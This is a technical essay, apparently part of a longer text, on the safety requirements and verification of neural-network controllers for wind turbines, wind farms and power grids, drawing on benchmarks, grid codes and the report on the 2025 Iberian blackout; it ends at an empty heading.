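A prime marks a rate of change. In the rotor equation, Ω is the rotor speed and J is the inertia of all the rotating parts. M_a is the torque from the wind and M_g is the generator torque. The equation divides M_g by the gearbox ratio i, which is 1/97 here, so the rotor speeds up whenever the wind's torque is more than 97 times the generator torque.

The tower equation models the tower top as a mass on a spring, with position x, mass m, damping c and stiffness k. Without wind, the top rests at x₀. The thrust F_a pushes it backwards. Both M_a and F_a depend on the blade pitch, the ratio of tip speed to wind speed, and the square of the wind speed relative to the rotor. This relative speed is the true wind speed minus x′, so it falls when the tower swings downwind, which damps the swing.

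A further equation models the blades as following their pitch command with a lag, like a damped spring: θ″ + 2ξω·θ′ + ω²(θ − θ_c) = 0. Here θ is the actual pitch, θ_c the commanded pitch, ω the actuator's natural frequency and ξ its damping ratio.

The plant then has five state variables, whereas detailed turbine simulators have several hundred. It leaves out the individual blades, sideways tower motion and differences in wind across the rotor. The simplified model is still hard to verify. In *Modeling the Wind Turbine Benchmark with PWA Hybrid Automata*, Kekatos, Forets and Frehse replaced the model's curves with straight pieces so that a verification tool could read it. The pieces allow up to 15.5 million combinations, and the paper's preliminary results cover only parts of the turbine. Kekatos, Forets and Frehse also found that the Simulink file contains rate limiters that the published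 equations lack, so a proof about the equations might not hold for the simulation that people test.

### A gust the generator cannot absorb

NREL's parameters show how quickly the rotor can run away. The rotor and generator together have an inertia of 43,784,700 kg·m², a figure NREL confirms in a forum thread, *What's the exact meaning of HubIner?*. At rated power the wind's torque and the generator's resistance are both about 4.18 million N·m. Suppose a gust raises the wind's torque by 20 percent while the generator torque stays where it was. The surplus is 836,000 N·m, and the rotor accelerates at

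836,000 / 43,784,700 = 0.019 rad/s²,

or 0.18 rpm every second. It goes from 12.1 rpm to the benchmark's limit of 14.3 in 12 seconds. The gust need not be dramatic. If the rotor's efficiency stays the same, a rise in wind speed from 11.4 to 12.1 m/s is enough.

The table shows how long the rotor takes to reach 14.3 rpm in three gusts, with the blade pitch fixed at 0°. The times are based on a constant torque from the wind, but this torque falls a little as the rotor speeds up, so the true times are somewhat longer.

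| Rise in the wind's torque | Wind speed after the gust (m/s) | Generator torque stays at rated | Generator torque follows the region 3 law | Generator torque at its cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8 | 24 s | 14 s | never |
| 20% | 12.1 | 12 s | 9 s | 24 s |
| 50% | 13.1 | 4.8 s | 4.2 s | 6.0 s |

The region 3 law holds power constant, and power is torque times speed, so the torque drops as the rotor speeds up. This is worse than leaving the torque unchanged. At its torque cap, the generator can absorb a 10 percent surplus, but it can only delay overspeed under a larger one. If the blades are stuck and the larger surplus lasts, the turbine is in the losing set for the speed limit, which means no torque command can keep the rotor within that limit.

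Pitch is far more effective. This turbine's blades settle at a pitch of 3.8° in a steady 12 m/s wind and 6.6° in a steady 13 m/s wind. At NREL's maximum rate of 8° per second, they can turn through either angle in under a second.

### The four requirements and the harm behind them

Schuler and colleagues list the quantities that need limits but give no values. The values come from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, give four formulas for runs of 630 seconds in wind between 8 and 16 m/s:

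| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blade pitch | □[30,630] θ ≤ 14.2 | the pitch never exceeds 14.2° |
| Generator torque | □[30,630] 21,000 ≤ M_g ≤ 47,500 | the commanded torque stays in this range (N·m) |
| Rotor speed | □[30,630] Ω ≤ 14.3 | the rotor never exceeds 14.3 rpm |
| Pitch error | □[30,630] ◇[0,5] \|θ − θ_c\| ≤ 1.6 | the pitch is never more than 1.6° from its command for longer than 5 seconds |

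Rotor speed is limited because a rotor that keeps accelerating eventually throws a blade or hits its own tower. The force pulling a blade away from the hub grows with the square of the rotor speed. At 14.3 rpm, 18 percent above rated, that force is 40 percent higher than at rated speed, and the blade tips move at 94 m/s instead of 80.

Too much torque overloads the gearbox and generator. The upper limit of 47,500 N·m is just above NREL's cap, so a controller with that cap can't exceed it. The lower limit is 21,000 N·m, but NREL's square law gives only about 20,200 N·m in a steady wind of 8 m/s, the weakest the benchmark allows. Unless the rotor curves in the GE model change that figure, the standard controller violates the lower limit in normal operation at that wind speed.

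If the blades don't follow their pitch commands, they can't shed power when a gust arrives. Allowing them five seconds to respond is generous, because a 50 percent power surplus takes the rotor to its speed limit in about that time. How closely the blades follow commands depends on the hydraulics or motors in the hub. *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026) compares pitch controllers on a full-scale pitch system from a 3-megawatt commercial turbine, with software simulating the inertia of the missing blade.

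The 14.2° limit on pitch is the hardest to justify as a safety limit. The GE list has only a lower limit, which keeps the blades from stalling, when the airflow separates from them. Pitching slightly past 14.2° doesn't break anything, since the blades can turn to 90° and do so to stop the turbine in an emergency. In a steady 16 m/s wind they settle at about 12.1°, so the requirement allows roughly two degrees of overshoot. Overshooting wastes power and suddenly reduces the thrust, which lets the tower swing forward. Overshoot is reasonable to measure, but it depends more on how well the controller is tuned than on whether the turbine is in danger.

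The competition's wind is also unusual. In one version, the tool may choose a new wind speed every five seconds, so the wind can double instantly, which real wind does not do across a whole rotor. But it never exceeds 16 m/s, although the turbine operates in winds of up to 25 m/s. Schuler and colleagues had warned that a set of winds broad enough to cover all real conditions also includes some that never occur.

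Ernst and colleagues caution that the simulation file contains an alternative setup that takes the wind from 13 preset records. The organisers could not establish how this setup interacts with the wind that a tool supplies, so they called the benchmark's status unresolved and exempted it from the independent validation used for the other models. If a violation was reported on this turbine that year, the simulation is worth rerunning before anyone relies on the result.

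### What the network controlled in the 2022 benchmark

Song and colleagues used this turbine in their 2022 benchmark, but they replaced only the torque controller with a neural network and left blade pitch to the classical PID controller. They considered it too ambitious for one network to replace two controllers with such different jobs.

The requirements then tested all concern pitch, although the training reward penalised breaches of the limits on torque and rotor speed. The hard safety requirement is the 14.2° limit. For steady state, the pitch must stay at or below 14° for 500 seconds, and for resilience it must return to 14° within five seconds of exceeding it. The soft requirement compares the pitch with zero. There is no liveness requirement.

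The network can affect the pitch only indirectly. If it applies too little torque, the rotor speeds up, and the PID controller turns the blades further out of the wind. Only a large error would break the pitch limit this way. At 16 m/s, one degree of pitch removes about 1.2 megawatts, so in steady wind the network would have to reduce torque by about half the rated value to push the pitch from 12.1° past the 14.2° limit. A network that reduced the turbine's output by a third would therefore still meet the limit.

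The test does not detect errors in the other direction. For example, suppose a network applies the maximum torque in a steady 10 m/s wind, where the square law gives about 31,500 N·m. The rotor slows down and produces less and less power. The blades stay at 0°, so the turbine meets every pitch requirement and gets a perfect soft score. A controller that correctly pitches the blades to 12° in strong wind gets a worse score.

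A violation in this test is still informative, because it is a real run of the closed loop in which the learned torque and the classical pitch controller together went past the limit. To blame the network, an engineer would have to repeat the run with the classical torque controller in the same wind. A pass says little about overspeed or an overloaded gearbox. Testing the same network against the competition's torque and rotor-speed formulas would cost almost nothing extra and would address both. (The scores themselves come under how learned controllers break their requirements.)

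### The system that stops an overspeeding rotor

Commercial turbines back up the controller with a separate protection system that monitors rotor speed. Above a set threshold, this system feathers the blades, turning them to about 90°, where the wind no longer drives them. Each blade usually has its own drive and stored energy, such as a battery, so the system still works when the power fails or one drive jams. A mechanical brake on the shaft can then hold the rotor.

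Loss of the grid connection shows why this is necessary. If the generator torque suddenly vanishes at rated power, the aerodynamic torque of 4.18 million N·m accelerates the rotor by 0.9 rpm every second. The rotor reaches 14.3 rpm in 2.4 seconds. Even a perfect torque controller cannot slow it, because there is no generator torque left to command. The blades can pitch by about 19° in that time if they are commanded to.

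The international design standard for turbines, IEC 61400-1, builds on the same division between control functions, which keep the turbine within its normal operating range, and protection functions, which must take over when control fails or a dangerous event occurs. Overspeed, generator faults, excessive vibration and twisted cables typically trigger protection. Protection has priority over control, and a single fault inside the protection system must not disable it. Designers must also calculate the loads for cases in which the controller fails, the turbine loses its grid connection or the protection system has a fault.

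The standard also prescribes the wind conditions for these calculations. Schuler and colleagues mention random turbulence of a given class and fixed gusts, including the worst expected in one year and in fifty. Manufacturers calculate the loads in simulations that include the controller, so they have to rerun the simulations if they replace it with a neural network.

Under this division, a learned controller belongs on the control side, and its worst errors in controlling rotor speed should end in a shutdown. A shutdown is much better than a destroyed rotor, but it still strains the turbine. Feathering the blades removes the thrust within seconds, and the tower, which had been leaning back under it, springs forward. A network that keeps triggering the protection system therefore wears the turbine out. The protection system also reacts only to what its sensors can detect at the moment, which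 doesn't include slow damage to a blade root.

### Fatigue and the damage-equivalent load

Metal and composite parts can break under loads far below their strength if the load rises and falls often enough. A turbine's blades, shaft and tower go through hundreds of millions of these load cycles. To compare two controllers, engineers reduce a long, irregular load record to one number, the damage-equivalent load (DEL). Schuler and colleagues define it as the amplitude of a regular reference cycle that would in theory cause the same damage as the actual mix of cycles.

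The first step is rainflow counting, an algorithm that breaks the record into closed cycles and sorts them by size. If n_j cycles have size S_j, and N is the number of reference cycles, then

DEL = (Σ n_j·S_jᵐ / N)^(1/m).

The exponent m depends on the material, and engineers commonly use about 4 for welded steel and about 10 for glass-fibre blades. If a blade goes through 1,000 cycles of size 100 and 10 of size 200, then with m = 10 each large cycle does 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the damage of a small one. The 10 large cycles together therefore do about ten times as much damage as the 1,000 small ones. For N = 1,000, the DEL is 127.

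Because of the exponent, small percentage increases in DEL also understate the added damage. A blade with a 10 percent higher DEL accumulates damage 2.6 times as fast. At 20 percent the factor is 6.2, and at 30 percent it is nearly 14.

Fatigue is hard to express in the requirements used for testing so far. Formulas using "always" and "eventually" compare a quantity with a threshold at each moment, but fatigue accumulates over time. The GE list does include a maximum DEL for the tower, as well as limits on the tower's bending moment and on how fast torque and pitch may change, but the competition's four formulas contain none of these.

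Classical control has made more progress here. *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines* (Khalili-Amirabadi, Jalaeian-Farimani and Ghane, 2026) reviews designs that include tower motion and drivetrain twist in the MPC's objective. It also covers a design that runs rainflow counting online, so the controller accounts for the part's stress history.

### Learned control of wind farms

Most work on reinforcement learning for wind energy in 2025 and 2026 deals with whole farms, and the controller usually sets yaw, the direction a turbine faces. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air that reduces the output of the turbines downwind. Most farms point every turbine into the wind, which researchers call greedy control. In wake steering, an upstream turbine turns slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the next turbine. The upstream turbine loses some power, but the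 farm as a whole can produce more. The drawback is that wake steering changes the pattern of loads on the blades.

Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the increase in blade loads in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They simulated three turbines in a row, each with its own network. Every 10 seconds, each network receives the farm's average wind speed and direction and its own turbine's yaw, along with a running average of each. It then sets a new yaw within 30° of the wind. The networks share one reward, which is the farm's percentage gain in power over greedy control, minus a penalty whenever the DEL at the blade roots rises by more than an allowed amount. The team trained versions that allowed increases of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and one with no limit.

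Calculating a DEL properly requires a long record and a detailed simulation, so another neural network estimated it at every step from ten-minute averages of the wind. After about 30,000 training steps, the penalties had fallen to zero for the 20 and 30 percent versions. The researchers then tested each version for 3,000 seconds in turbulence that was not used in training. Every version produced more power than greedy control, and the 20 and 30 percent versions had lower loads than the unlimited one. The 10 percent version exceeded its limit and, as one would expect from that, produced more power than the 20 percent version.

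The method can't rule this out, because the limit is a term in a reward, as in the cruise-control benchmark, and extra power can offset extra load. The limit also compares only the most heavily loaded turbine under the networks with the most heavily loaded one under greedy control. The DEL of a turbine that normally carries half the maximum load could therefore double without any penalty, and with m = 10 its blades would then accumulate fatigue damage about a thousand times as fast. Åstrand and colleagues also used the same estimating network to train and evaluate the controllers. They acknowledge that its averaging may hide the effect of yaw oscillations, and they recommend checking with rainflow counting and many more turbulence records.

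Noise is easier to limit than fatigue because it can be checked against a limit at any moment. In *Noise Steering*, de Frutos, Corban and colleagues (2026) trained a network to set both yaw and power for six simulated turbines near a protected area with a 40-decibel limit. The network kept to the limit and reduced the farm's power by 2 percent on average, compared with 17 percent for the industry's usual method of slowing the turbines. It learned in a fast, simple simulator, and its performance largely carried over to a more detailed one. However, the simple noise model differed from the detailed one by about 1 decibel, and an operator facing fines would want a margin to cover that difference. It is large relative to the problem, since the farm exceeded the limit by only 4 decibels at its loudest before noise control.

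None of these networks could safely start learning on a working farm. Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, found that an untrained network on a simulated four-turbine farm produced about 12 percent less power than greedy control. Training the network first to imitate a conventional optimiser removed almost all of that loss. After 500,000 further training steps, it produced just over 6 percent more power than greedy control, compared with a gain of 5.96 percent from a conventional lookup table of yaw angles. Their reward counts only power, whereas the benchmark example in *WFCRL* (2025), an open set of simulated farms for this kind of research, also accounts for fatigue.

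Only one of these studies used physical turbines, and they were models. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control*, Su, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a network on three turbines with rotors 1.1 metres across in a wind tunnel in Milan. The network learned only from recorded data, not by experimenting on the turbines. A turntable under the turbines replayed five days of wind directions from a site in northern Germany in 90 minutes. The farm produced about 10 percent more power than under greedy control, and roughly as much as with a well-calibrated lookup table. Su and colleagues describe the difference between the network and the table as probably too small to measure on a full-size farm. They penalised large yaw angles as a stand-in for structural load but reported no load measurements, and they leave commercial farms to future work.

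In the wind tunnel, a standard classical controller handled torque and pitch on each turbine, and the network only chose which direction the turbines faced. Under this arrangement, the classical controller enforces the fast limits on rotor speed and torque. The network mostly affects damage that builds up slowly, which a 90-minute test is too short to reveal.

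## Smart grids: limits on frequency and voltage

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries must always supply as much power as customers are using. In a car or a turbine, usually only one controller sets each command, but a grid has thousands of controllers with different owners, all acting on the same two quantities, frequency and voltage.

Mains electricity is an alternating current, which in Europe goes through 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The large generators in power stations turn in step with it. When customers use more power than the stations are producing, the energy of the spinning generators makes up the shortfall, so they slow down together and the frequency falls across the whole grid. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

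Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. It differs from place to place, so it can be too high in one region and too low in the next. Engineers often state it per unit (pu), as a fraction of the nominal value. On a 400-kilovolt (kV) line, 1.05 pu is 420 kV.

In a smart grid, sensors, communication links and computers adjust equipment automatically, including equipment on customers' premises. A microgrid is a small network, such as one on an island or a campus, that has its own generation and can run disconnected from the main grid. Controllable devices include batteries, wind farms and flexible loads such as car chargers. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert direct current to alternating current and can change their output within a fraction of a second.

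### How fast the frequency falls

The swing equation, in its simplest form, gives the speed of the fall:

rate of change of frequency = ΔP·f₀ / (2H)

Here ΔP is the power deficit as a share of the system's total power, and f₀ is the nominal frequency. The inertia constant H is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply that total power from their stored energy alone. The factor of 2 appears because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1 percent drop in the machines' speed releases about 2 percent of their stored energy.

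If a grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses 5 percent of its supply, the frequency falls at 0.05 × 50 / (2 × 4) = 0.31 Hz per second. The table shows how long the frequency takes to reach two limits if nothing responds.

| Inertia constant (s) | Rate of fall (Hz/s) | Time to 49.2 Hz (s) | Time to 47.5 Hz (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.21 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 4 |
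| 1 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 2 |

Halving a grid's inertia halves the time a controller has to respond. Losing 5 percent of generation would be extreme for Continental Europe, but a single generator may supply a fifth of a microgrid's power. If the microgrid has an inertia constant of 2 seconds, losing that generator would lower the frequency from 50 Hz to 49.2 Hz in about a third of a second.

Inertia is falling because inverters have no spinning mass. The European Commission's *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, would therefore require many inverter-connected plants to imitate the stabilising behaviour of spinning generators. In Continental Europe, it would also require batteries to start helping once the frequency drops below 49.8 Hz, with an idle battery reaching full power at 49.3 Hz by default. A battery could take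 at most half a second to change its output. With an inertia constant of 1 second, the frequency in the example passes 49.8 Hz after 0.16 seconds and 49.2 Hz after 0.64 seconds, so the slowest battery the draft allows would still be responding at 49.2 Hz.

While this response is active, it overrides any other command that would lower the battery's output. A neural network could still control when the battery charges and discharges, but a fixed control law would take over in an emergency.

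### What the grid codes require

The European Union sets limits for both the grid and the devices connected to it. Its 2017 grid operation rules limit how far frequency and voltage may deviate. Its 2016 generator connection code specifies which deviations a generator must tolerate without disconnecting, an ability called ride-through. A European Commission draft would replace the connection code and extend it to batteries and to electric cars that feed power back to the grid.

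| Quantity | Limit in Continental Europe | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency | 49.95 to 50.05 Hz, except for 15,000 minutes a year | grid |
| Frequency after a sudden loss | within 0.8 Hz of nominal at worst, and within 0.2 Hz once it settles | grid |
| Voltage, 300 to 400 kV | 0.90 to 1.05 pu | grid |
| Voltage, 110 to 300 kV | 0.90 to 1.118 pu | grid |
| Frequency ride-through | 49 to 51 Hz indefinitely; 47.5 to 48.5 Hz for at least 30 minutes | generators |
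| Rate-of-change ride-through | each grid operator sets it; in the draft, 2 Hz/s over 0.5 s and 1.25 Hz/s over 2 s | generators |
| Low-voltage ride-through | a dip to between 0.05 and 0.15 pu for 0.14 to 0.25 s | larger wind and solar farms |
| High-voltage ride-through | in the draft, 1.3 pu for 0.1 s and 1.2 pu for up to 60 s | generators |

If the frequency falls from 50 Hz at 1.25 Hz per second for 2 seconds, it reaches 47.5 Hz, the lowest frequency a generator has to tolerate. According to the conference programme *Wind & Solar Track*, a speaker from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, expects the new code to enter into force by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Most of the code's requirements would apply to new plants two years later.

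Two of the grid's limits translate directly into signal temporal logic. For a run of T seconds, with f as the frequency and V as the voltage at a given point on the 400 kV network, they are:

- □[0,T] (49.2 ≤ f ≤ 50.8)
- □[0,T] (0.90 ≤ V ≤ 1.05), at every such point

The frequency formula holds only for losses up to the size that operators plan for, which is 3,000 megawatts (MW) in Continental Europe. Engineers should also rescale the frequency and voltage formulas before joining them with "and", by dividing each margin by its allowed deviation. Without rescaling, the frequency formula has a robustness of 0.8 in a perfectly healthy grid and the voltage formula 0.05. "And" takes the smaller number, so voltage would almost entirely guide an automated search.

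Recovery requirements need similar care. Great Britain's limits, in *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127*, include a return to within 0.5 Hz of nominal in one minute. Written with "eventually", this would accept a frequency that passes through the permitted band for an instant and leaves again. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2019), in *Controller Synthesis of Wind Turbine Generator and Energy Storage System*, avoid the problem. Their American example requires the frequency to be within 0.5 Hz of 60 Hz after 2 seconds and within 0.3 Hz after 20. If the disturbance comes at time zero, the formula is

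□[2,T] (59.5 ≤ f ≤ 60.5) and □[20,T] (59.7 ≤ f ≤ 60.3).

The frequency has to enter each band by its deadline and stay there.

### Reactive power

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power flow that shuttles back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines. It does no useful work on average. Supplying it raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A plant connected through a line with resistance R and reactance X changes the voltage at its end by roughly

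ΔV ≈ R·P + X·Q,

with everything per unit. P is the power the plant exports and Q is the reactive power it supplies, which is negative if it absorbs. On high-voltage lines X is much larger than R, so Q matters more.

If R = 0.01 and X = 0.1, a solar farm that exports 1 pu of real power (P) and absorbs 0.3 pu of reactive power (Q) changes the voltage by 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02 pu. At a fixed power factor, which keeps the ratio of Q to P constant, halving the farm's output also halves its absorption, and the effect shrinks to −0.01 pu. The voltage therefore rises by 0.01 pu, or 4 kV on a 400 kV line. If the farm disconnects, the voltage rises by 8 kV from its starting level. If the farm kept absorbing 0.3 pu at half output, the voltage would fall slightly instead.

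### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, rising voltage brought down the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal. It was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first with this cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report of the 49-member expert panel that investigated it.

In the half hour before, power had twice begun to oscillate between parts of the grid. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps left the lines more lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's timeline of what followed:

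| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:32:00 | voltage rises at many points; large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
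| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | the last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the first of these trips. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants still running.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the failure to several weaknesses. Renewable plants ran at fixed power factor, so they didn't respond to voltage. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Staff switched shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) by hand, and about 42 percent of the reactors' capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on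 their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kV. According to Power Magazine, some plants tripped below the thresholds that applied to them.

No learned controller appears among the causes the panel identified. The controls that failed were fixed ratios, badly chosen protection settings and manual switches.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that inertia on the day of the Iberian blackout was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even significantly higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were meant for low frequency. They disconnect customers, which reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage further.

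The official classification rules also did not count Spain's overvoltage before the blackout as a violation. According to the part of the panel's report reproduced in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds. The rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. In signal temporal logic, that rule is roughly □[0,T] ◇[0,30] (V ≤ 1.1), and Spain's voltage satisfied it all the way into the blackout. Engineers who trained or tested a voltage controller against this formula would have no warning of the cascade.

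The remedies are mostly conventional. The panel recommended that generators respond to voltage and that operators automate the shunt reactors. The Commission's draft makes voltage control the default mode and requires high-voltage ride-through even from small rooftop systems.

### Many controllers on one network

A plant that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment but can harm everyone else on the grid, as the blackout showed. A car that brakes hard may also endanger the car behind, but a plant's disconnection affects every nearby device on the grid within a fraction of a second.

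Controllers can also destabilise a grid while trying to help. Suppose an inverter measures the voltage error e at regular intervals and adjusts its reactive power by −k·e each time. The adjustment changes the voltage by −X·k·e, so the error that remains is

e·(1 − k·X).

With k·X = 0.3, the error shrinks by 30 percent per step, so the inverter would appear safe if tested alone. If n identical inverters at the same point act at the same moment, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.3n, and the voltage settles only if n is at most six. With five inverters the factor is −0.5, so the voltage overshoots but still settles. With ten it is −2, so the error doubles at every step and the voltage alternates between too high and too low.

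The limit depends just as much on the network's layout. Lines trip in storms, and operators switch others out for maintenance. If losing a line doubles X, the limit drops from six inverters to three, even though no controller has changed. The car's plant equations, by contrast, stay nearly the same from day to day. Anyone proving a property of a grid controller therefore has to state which layouts the proof covers and what it assumes about every other controller.

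### Frequency response

Some researchers use neural networks to support grid frequency in the first seconds after a disturbance. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with wind turbines. A turbine can briefly deliver more power than the wind provides by slowing its rotor. The 5-megawatt NREL turbine stores about 35 megajoules of kinetic energy at rated speed. Slowing the rotor by 10 percent releases 19 percent of that, enough to supply an extra half megawatt for 13 seconds if the wind's torque doesn't change much. The rotor then has to regain its speed, which takes power back from the grid, so a controller that draws too much energy from the rotor can cause a second dip in frequency.

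Their expert is an offline optimiser. For each of many sampled disturbances, it computes the smallest turbine commands that keep the frequency within its limit, using a model with four state variables: the diesel generator's speed, its mechanical power, its fuel valve and the turbine rotor's speed. The network learns to imitate these commands, under a training constraint that forces the closed loop to be stable (the section on proof for unlimited time explains how such guarantees work).

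The stability constraint requires the frequency to settle after a disturbance, but the frequency may exceed its limit first. The optimiser enforces that limit only on the sampled disturbances, and the network only approximates the optimiser. The stability proof covers only the four-variable model, whereas the real microgrid is nonlinear and much larger.

Kamal and colleagues therefore tested the neural network in a detailed electromagnetic simulation of a modified version of the standard IEEE 33-node test system, with diesel generators and wind turbines. They did not test it on a physical turbine or a live grid. They state in their summary that the controllers always keep the frequency within its bounds, but in their list of contributions they write only that deviations stay "close to" the limits when several turbines act together. The weaker claim is not enough for a hard safety requirement,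 which allows no deviation beyond the limits.

### Voltage control

To control voltage, the neural network usually sets the reactive power of inverters on the distribution grid, the lower-voltage part of the grid that serves homes and businesses. Rooftop solar raises the voltage at midday, and car charging lowers it in the evening. A classical optimiser needs an accurate map of the lines to calculate the best settings, and many distribution companies don't have one. A neural network can learn from measurements instead. Researchers mostly train and test such controllers on simulations of feeders, the lines that run from a substation to customers.

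The inverter calculation above also applies to these networks. The slope of a trained network's response to small voltage errors around an operating point corresponds to k. If training makes this slope steep at a voltage that is rare in the data, the grid may oscillate when that voltage occurs, even if it is stable on ordinary days. A test with one learned inverter would not reveal this, so the simulation needs to include as many learned inverters as the real feeder will have, along with the protection settings that disconnect them.

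### Switching lines

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing how the grid is connected. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes Learning to Run a Power Network, the usual simulated test for this kind of control. The central measurement, ρ, is a line's load divided by its thermal limit. If ρ stays above 1 for too long, the line may disconnect, and its power moves to other lines.

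Switching is cheap compared with paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many options to check one by one. If a substation has two busbars, the metal bars that connect its lines, and ten lines or other elements that can each attach to either busbar, there are 2⁹ = 512 distinct arrangements. Ten such substations have about 10²⁷ combined arrangements.

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapt AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, to control a power grid. Before each switching action, the program tries out sequences of actions on a model of the grid, and a neural network guides the search towards the most promising ones. The researchers compared how well different versions kept a simulated grid running and concluded that pure reinforcement learning was not sufficient. The reliable version needed a few rules from grid engineering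 and a simple binary reward. It also worked better when the network received only the line loads as input.

Real operators must meet a stricter requirement than keeping a simulated grid running. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must survive the loss of any single element. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 0.6 times their limit (ρ = 0.6). An agent that leaves them there gets the full survival score as long as both stay in service. If one trips, however, the other has to carry 1.2 times its limit. If both had been at ρ = 0.45, the remaining line would carry 0.9 times its limit.

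## How learned controllers break their requirements

A controller fails when the closed loop breaks a requirement that another controller could have met with the same sensor readings and plant. Test logs also contain violations with other causes, and retraining the network will not fix those.

### Violations the controller did not cause

Some violations are unavoidable because the test starts with the car in the losing set, where it will crash whatever the network does. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, rule out such starting states before trying to prove that a highway car is safe. When a car is closing on the one ahead, engineers can check whether a crash was unavoidable by repeating the run with full braking from the start. If the car still crashes, no controller could have passed the test.

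Other violations begin with perception errors. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, McCarty and Chen (2023) attacked cruise control that uses a neural network to interpret camera images. They altered the images slightly at the most dangerous moments, and their success rate in causing hazards was about 143 times that of the comparison attacks. In such a crash, the controller responds to a wrong estimate of the gap to the car ahead, as a classical controller would. Replaying the run with the true gap shows whether the controller would have braked in time.

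The plant model can also be wrong. Prebet and colleagues found an example in the simulator for a 2025 verification challenge. According to the written specification, the network's "brake" command always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default setup it only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would still speed up. A network could therefore issue the brake command at the right moment and still drive into the car ahead.

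Every radar has some measurement error, and a controller has to tolerate errors up to the sensor's rated accuracy. If the requirements don't state that accuracy, engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a crash was caused by a perception error or a controller failure.

### The 2022 benchmark

In 2022, Song and colleagues made the first broad public comparison of learned and classical controllers. They trained networks to replace all or part of the built-in classical controller in each of nine simulated systems. For each system, they tried several reinforcement-learning algorithms, rewards and network settings and kept the best results. They then ran the learned and classical controllers on 100 randomly generated inputs.

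| System | Classical controller | Hard safety in the random runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | MPC | no violations by any controller |
| Lane keeping | MPC | no violations by the classical controller or one learned controller |
| Automatic parking | MPC | learned controllers worse |
| Chemical reactor | MPC | about equal |
| Rocket landing | MPC | learned controller worse |
| Engine fuel control | PI with feed-forward | no violations by the classical controller or one learned controller |
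| Wind turbine | PID and lookup table | learned controllers worse |
| Steam condenser | PID | learned controllers better |
| Water tank | PID | learned controllers better |

The classical controllers did as well as the learned ones or better in seven of the nine systems. Song and colleagues say the learned controllers did worse in only two, the turbine and the parking system, but their detailed results show that they also did worse in the rocket.

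These runs can only reveal frequent failures. A controller that breaks a limit in 3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. The clean results for cruise control are therefore weak evidence of how the controllers would compare over a year of driving.

Song and colleagues suggest that a single network struggles when it must meet many requirements or issue several commands at once, because rewarding some requirements can overshadow others. Their results only partly support this. Parking and the rocket both fit the explanation, since parking requires a speed and a steering angle and the rocket has two thrusters. Most of the algorithms they tried on the rocket produced no acceptable controller.

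The turbine fits less well. Its reward combined several limits, but its network issues only one command and can affect the tested blade pitch only indirectly. Lane keeping is also a poor fit. Its network only has to steer, yet just one of the four learned controllers avoided violations. Song and colleagues suspect that differences in rewards, network design, training time and algorithms explain the results.

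The turbine results also contradict each other. In the detailed results, the learned controllers broke the pitch limit many times in random runs, but in the paper, an automated search found violations only by the classical controller. A search that starts from random inputs should have easily found violations that frequent. The two sets of results may describe different networks, or someone may have mislabelled a column. I would give the turbine comparison almost no weight until someone reruns it.

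### Later comparisons

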